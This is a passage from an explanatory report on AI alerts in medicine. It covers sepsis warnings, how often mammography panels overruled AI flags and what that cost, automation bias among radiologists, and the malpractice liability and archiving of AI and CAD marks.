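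Opinions like these don't show how many true warnings staff ignored. To count them, researchers need to determine which patients had sepsis by some means other than the alert, when the alert appeared, and whether treatment had already begun. An alert that appears after a doctor has ordered antibiotics may be accurate, but it calls for no response.

*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, describes a Thai trial that compared a machine-learning alert with ordinary care in an emergency department. With the alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% without it. So of every 40 patients who would otherwise have waited longer than an hour, the alert helped about 8. The other 32 may have had a correct warning that staff answered late, a warning that came too late, or no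 warning. The share of timely warnings in this group that staff answered late could therefore be anywhere from zero, if the alert flagged only the 8 in time, to about 80%, if it flagged all 40.

Mustafa, Lorenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar*, studied the records of 1,922 children admitted in 2019. The system raised an alert for 659 of them on admission, and staff managed 54 of these (8.2%) as sepsis. Cultures were positive for 102 of the children with an alert, so at least 48 of those 102 did not get formal sepsis treatment.

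Those 48 are not a count of ignored true warnings, because most of the positive cultures came from urine, and a child can have a urinary infection without sepsis. Staff had also taken blood cultures from 80% of the children with alerts, so they had at least considered infection in most of them.

The accuracy figures that Mustafa and colleagues report can't be used to work out how many alerts were true, because they contradict the study's count of 659 alerts. The study reports that 220 children met the criteria for sepsis and that the alert caught 9.7% of them, or about 21. It also reports that the alert did not fire for 87.6% of the other children, which leaves about 211 false alerts and a total of about 232.

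*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found 48 studies that had examined alerts from wearable monitors, and 30 reported mainly negative effects. Nurses and doctors sometimes ignored alarms, including some that could have meant a patient was deteriorating, but the review does not report how many of those patients were. Staff also sometimes deliberately switched the alarms off, and published override rates do not count alarms that were switched off.

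## When is it right to dismiss a mark, and what does a wrong dismissal cost?

Reviewers of drug alerts sometimes approved an override even though the patient later came to harm, and dismissed marks should be judged the same way. A reader is right to dismiss a mark if the chance of cancer is too low to justify a recall, even if the woman turns out to have cancer.

A later diagnosis can't settle whether a single dismissal was right, but many diagnoses together can show what accepting more marks would have gained and what harm it would have done.

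### The price of accepting every flag

Warren and colleagues report that panels in the NHS arbitration study overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer and 2,307 without it. Accepting all 2,400 flags would have meant about 25 false recalls for each woman with cancer. The AI is known to have boxed the cancer itself in only 48 of the 93 women. If only those 48 are counted, there would have been about 48 false recalls per cancer (2,307 divided by 48).

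In the study, the PPV of a recall was 18% with two human readers and 20% with the AI as second reader, or 4.6 and 4.0 false recalls per cancer. Accepting every flag would have raised the AI arm's recall rate from 3.9% to about 9%, adding one false recall for every 20 women screened.

The comparison with 4 or 5 is a little unfair to the rejected flags, because that figure is an average that includes many obvious cancers, and the least promising recalls a panel accepts always have a worse yield. In Stockholm, the panel recalled about 28 healthy women for each cancer when a single radiologist had raised the flag. Recalling 25 per cancer would therefore have been in line with the panel's practice, but recalling 48 would not.

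Percentages from the human arm of the NHS study imply that the panels overruled human suspicions about roughly 2,330 healthy women and 56 women with cancer, or 42 to 1. The proportion of women with cancer was somewhat higher among the AI's rejected flags if all of them count, but perhaps lower if only those whose cancer the AI marked in the right place do. The panels do not seem to have held the AI's flags to a very different standard.

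They also sorted the AI's flags well overall. The flags they upheld included about 344 women with cancer and 817 without, or 2.4 false recalls per cancer, compared with 25 among the flags they rejected. Most of that success came from cancers that clinicians had found at the original screen.

Whether accepting all the rest would have been worthwhile depends on how many false recalls finding one cancer is worth. The threshold example in the section on false marks assumed that recall becomes worthwhile at a 3% chance of cancer, which makes finding one cancer worth about 32 false recalls. At that rate, finding 93 cancers would justify 2,307 false recalls, but finding 48 would not.

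A panel would do much better if it could pick out the marks most likely to be cancer. Suppose it ranked the dismissed marks by suspicion and recalled women from the top of the list until it had found half of the 48 marked cancers. The number of false recalls would then depend on how reliably the ranking put marked cancers above false marks. The table uses the same bell-curve model and two skill levels as before.

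| Rejected flags that the panel accepts | Extra cancers | Extra false recalls | False recalls per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, counting every woman with cancer | 93 | 2,307 | 25 |
| All, counting only cancers with a box on them | 48 | 2,307 | 48 |
| The most suspicious, ranked with 88% skill | 24 | about 110 | about 5 |
| The most suspicious, ranked with 68% skill | 24 | about 590 | about 24 |

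With good ranking of the marks, the panel could recover half of the marked cancers while recalling the usual number of healthy women per cancer found, but with poor ranking it would recall five times as many. The difficulty is choosing which marks to accept, and a panel that just accepted more of them would mostly recall healthy women.

The panels had already looked at these flags and rejected them, so trying harder probably wouldn't have produced the better ranking. That ranking would need information they lacked, such as a score for each box or an AI's comparison of the images with earlier ones. Nobody has shown that either would reach 88% on cancers this faint.

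### What a delay does to the woman

Of the 93 women, 13 had screen-detected cancers. If a panel in live screening had sent them home, those detectable cancers would have remained for up to three years. The 28 women with interval cancers probably learned of them by noticing a symptom, and the 52 with next-round cancers went undiagnosed for about three years.

Subelack and colleagues cite research linking interval cancers to higher mortality and more invasive treatment than screen-detected cancers. In their Swiss sample of 119 interval cancers, the average tumour was 21 mm across, 58% were at stage II or later, and at least 23% had spread to the lymph nodes.

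These comparisons exaggerate the harm done by the delay, because fast-growing cancers are more likely to appear between screens and would be more dangerous whenever they were found. A fairer test compares interval cancers that had visible signs on the earlier mammogram with those that had none. The 37 with visible signs averaged 18.5 mm at diagnosis and the 82 without averaged 22.0 mm, a difference that chance could explain. Seven of the 37 had already spread to distant organs, compared with 4 of the 82. The contrast is disturbing, but it comes from a table with many comparisons, and the overall distribution of stages did not differ significantly.

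Cancers found at the next screening round had usually caused no noticeable symptoms for three years, so on average they probably grow more slowly than cancers diagnosed between rounds. Finding one earlier could still spare a woman some treatment, or save her life if it was about to spread. For other women, an earlier diagnosis would only have meant knowing about the cancer for longer.

### Would a recall have found the cancer?

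A recall helps only if the further tests find the cancer. In the Swiss programme, clinicians had investigated 16 of the 119 women at the earlier screen, some with a biopsy, without finding cancer. Fifteen of these women were among the 37 whose cancers showed visible signs in retrospect. So in about two-fifths of the apparently missed cancers, a reader had recalled the woman and the further tests had found no cancer.

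The sample leaves out every woman whose further tests found a cancer, since hers would count as screen-detected, so two-fifths is not the failure rate for such recalls. The tests may also have concerned a different part of the breast. But an AI would not have helped all of these women. The software in the Swiss study gave 10 of the 16 a score of at least 50 out of 100, and a flag would only have prompted the clinic to investigate women it had already investigated.

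At least 35 of the NHS study's 48 correctly marked cancers were interval or next-round cancers. If tests at the time could have confirmed only half of those, the number of recoverable cancers would fall to about 30, and the number of false recalls from accepting every flag would rise to about 75 per recoverable cancer. The true share is unknown because no clinic recalled these women based on the AI's marks.

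### False recall and overdiagnosis

A woman with a false recall goes back for more X-rays or an ultrasound, and sometimes a biopsy, and waits for the result believing she may have cancer. The harm to each woman is usually much smaller than that of a missed cancer, but there would have been 2,307 such women in the NHS study. Extra clinic visits also take up appointments and staff that other patients need.

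Overdiagnosis is the detection of a cancer that would never have troubled the woman in her lifetime. She may have surgery and radiotherapy and gain nothing from them. Doctors can't tell which women were overdiagnosed, because once they treat a cancer, they can't know what it would have done untreated.

The NHS calculation leaves out overdiagnosis. Some of the 2,307 women may have had a very slow-growing cancer that nobody found during follow-up. The study counted them as healthy, but in practice a clinic that recalled and biopsied one of them would have recorded a detected cancer. A programme that accepted more AI flags could therefore report more cancers, with a higher PPV than the calculation predicts, partly because it was finding cancers that did not need treatment.

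This matters most for in situ cancers, because some never become invasive. In Stockholm, they seem to have been about twice as common among cancers flagged only by the AI as among those flagged by a radiologist. The reader cannot tell whether dismissing a correct mark on one of these would spare a woman an unnecessary operation or let an invasive cancer develop.

### When the computer is wrong and the reader follows it

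To accept more correct marks, readers have to give the software more weight, which exposes them to automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an early demonstration of this bias in mammography by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in 2023.

Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading suspicion. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made up the ratings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

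| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave more wrong ratings than right ones after a wrong suggestion. The experiment's design partly encouraged this, because all the earlier suggestions had been correct. The experiment also tested suggested ratings, which a busy reader can adopt, whereas a mark leaves the reader to decide what the spot is. According to RSNA, Dratsch suggested showing users the probability behind each output and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions.

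The study by Taib and colleagues, published in full in July 2026, used real AI output and NHS readers with a median of 14 years' experience. On normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers recalled fewer women than they had without AI. On the 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark, median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, so a typical reader missed about four or five more of them.

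Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, concludes that the readers handled false prompts well. That conclusion is generous, because a typical reader still wanted to recall more than half of the healthy women the AI marked.

Both results could also mean that readers had become stricter by the second session, which was always the one with AI. Stricter readers would miss more cancers and recall fewer healthy women, which is the pattern the researchers found. Readers' accuracy on the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly would help separate the explanations, because readers who were stricter overall should have missed more of those too, but the abstract does not report it. Eye tracking offers some support for automation bias, since readers' eyes settled on fewer points per second when the AI had missed the cancer (0.44 against 0.47), though the difference is small.

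Evidence from brain scans also suggests that experience protects readers against false marks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (weak, bulging arteries) on 20 scans with and without AI. When the AI added false marks, inexperienced readers' "unremarkable" ratings fell from 19 of 30 to 7 of 30, while very experienced readers' ratings stayed at 19 of 30. Experience may help less when there is no mark, because a reader has nothing to examine and reject.

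The mammography researchers advised software makers to focus on reducing missed cancers, since human readers can dismiss false prompts, according to AuntMinnie. They also advised against adding prompts, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no prompts to 34 seconds with four or more. For any given algorithm, reducing missed cancers conflicts with limiting prompts. The first recommendation also relies on readers to dismiss false marks without dismissing correct ones, which they often fail to do when the cancer is faint.

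### What jurors make of a rejected flag

A radiologist who rejects a correct mark may also have to defend the decision in court. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 participants acted as jurors. They tended to judge a radiologist more harshly for missing an abnormality that an AI had found than for missing one when no AI was involved. They were less harsh when told how often the AI made mistakes, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*.

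The same research group then tested whether it mattered if the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a patient with a brain bleed. The AI correctly flagged the CT scan, but the radiologist saw no bleed, and the patient received a blood thinner and suffered permanent brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result visible, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. When the radiologist had read the scan first without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did.

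Even with the better of the two arrangements, which American rules already required for CAD in mammography, slightly more than half of the participants sided with the patient.

AJMC (2026) notes that the experiment cannot predict real verdicts. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, and the radiologist's lawyers could explain that most AI flags are false. A brain bleed on an emergency scan is also very different from a faint shadow on a screening mammogram, and the participants may have judged the radiologist by how obvious a bleed sounds.

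Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested a different kind of decision, the choice of a chemotherapy dose for a patient who then came to harm. American laypeople, German laypeople and German physicians rated the reasonableness of the doctor's choice from 1 to 7. The physicians' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed expert witnesses. When the AI's advice matched standard care, all three groups rated rejecting it 0.5 to 0.7 points less reasonable than accepting it. When the advice was non-standard, they rated accepting and rejecting it about equally reasonable.

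How this applies to mammography depends on what counts as standard care for a doubtful mark. If most radiologists would have recalled the woman, rejecting the mark looks like the first case. If most would have sent her home, it looks more like the second, where rejection carried no penalty.

R. James Brenner, a radiologist and lawyer, had made a similar case for CAD with colleagues at Stanford University and R2 Technology, which made CAD systems. Diagnostic Imaging's *Ignoring breast CAD findings need not breach standard of care* reports that they examined 172 subtle cancers on earlier mammograms that a clinic had read as normal. Five radiologists read the mammograms without knowing the outcome, and none would have recalled the woman for 82 of the cancers. CAD marked 29% of those 82. A radiologist who dismissed one of those marks would have made the same decision as all five. Brenner said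 that the legal test for negligence is "not accuracy, but reasonableness", so a radiologist still needs a reason for not recalling a woman when CAD marks a truly suspicious lesion.

The experiments suggest that jurors may not apply that test so dispassionately. If so, radiologists have an incentive to accept flags they think are wrong. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that patients then face anxiety and extra tests. A woman who has a needless recall is much less likely to sue than one whose cancer a radiologist missed, so the threat of a lawsuit pushes radiologists almost entirely toward recall.

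### Are the marks kept, and can a court see them?

A jury can weigh a rejected mark only if someone can show that it existed. By the time the Ohio Court of Appeals decided *Gray v. Fairview Gen. Hosp* (2004), CAD output had been used as evidence in an American court, but that case did not involve a rejected mark. Michael Ulissey, co-author of the Plano study, was an expert witness for the radiologists being sued. He ran CAD on the patient's 1998 mammogram, and the software did not mark the area where she said they had overlooked the cancer. The jury found for the radiologists, and the appeal judges upheld the decision to admit his evidence.

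No radiologist had seen and rejected those marks. The case established in one Ohio district that a court could admit CAD results. In *CAD results as evidence in Ohio trial may open door*, Ridley quotes Brenner's group as saying that other courts might find the reasoning persuasive. Presumably a patient's lawyer could use the same method to show that software would have found the cancer.

AuntMinnie (2005) reported that radiologists and lawyers disagreed about whether to keep the original marks. Matthew Freedman of Georgetown University advised keeping them, since a radiologist without the record can't show that CAD missed the cancer too. Leonard Berlin, another radiologist, said radiologists had no obligation to keep them after signing the report, and he expected a jury to assume an error if CAD had marked the place where a cancer developed. Running the software again years later might not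 reproduce the original marks, because CAD could mark a spot on one run and not on the next.

*Legal Ramifications of Computer Aided Detection in Mammography* (Mezrich and Siegel, 2013) reports a survey of 45 readers of two breast-imaging and radiology websites. About 24% routinely archived CAD output and 71% rarely or never did, while 82% worried that archived marks could lead to more lawsuits or greater liability. Discarding the marks also carries a legal risk, called spoliation. Siegel told Diagnostic Imaging that if evidence that belonged in the medical record is missing, a jury must presume it was unfavourable, and he advised saving the marks.

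The survey was small and its respondents chose to take part, but it helps explain why so few clinics could say how often their radiologists had dismissed correct CAD marks, since fear of a lawsuit gave clinics a reason to delete the evidence.

Clinics that use AI face the same choice without a settled rule. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, says in *Discussing AI findings in the patient record* (2026) that many providers are still working out their own policies on disclosing and keeping AI results. Lawyers quoted by Epstein Becker Green on medical AI in general would ask whether an output materially informed the clinical decision, and would leave confidence scores out of the patient's record. Under that advice, a clinic might keep the box that a panel rejected and store its score elsewhere. Anyone reviewing the decision later would need both, because a reader who could see the score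 has much less excuse for dismissing a box scored 95 than one scored 10.
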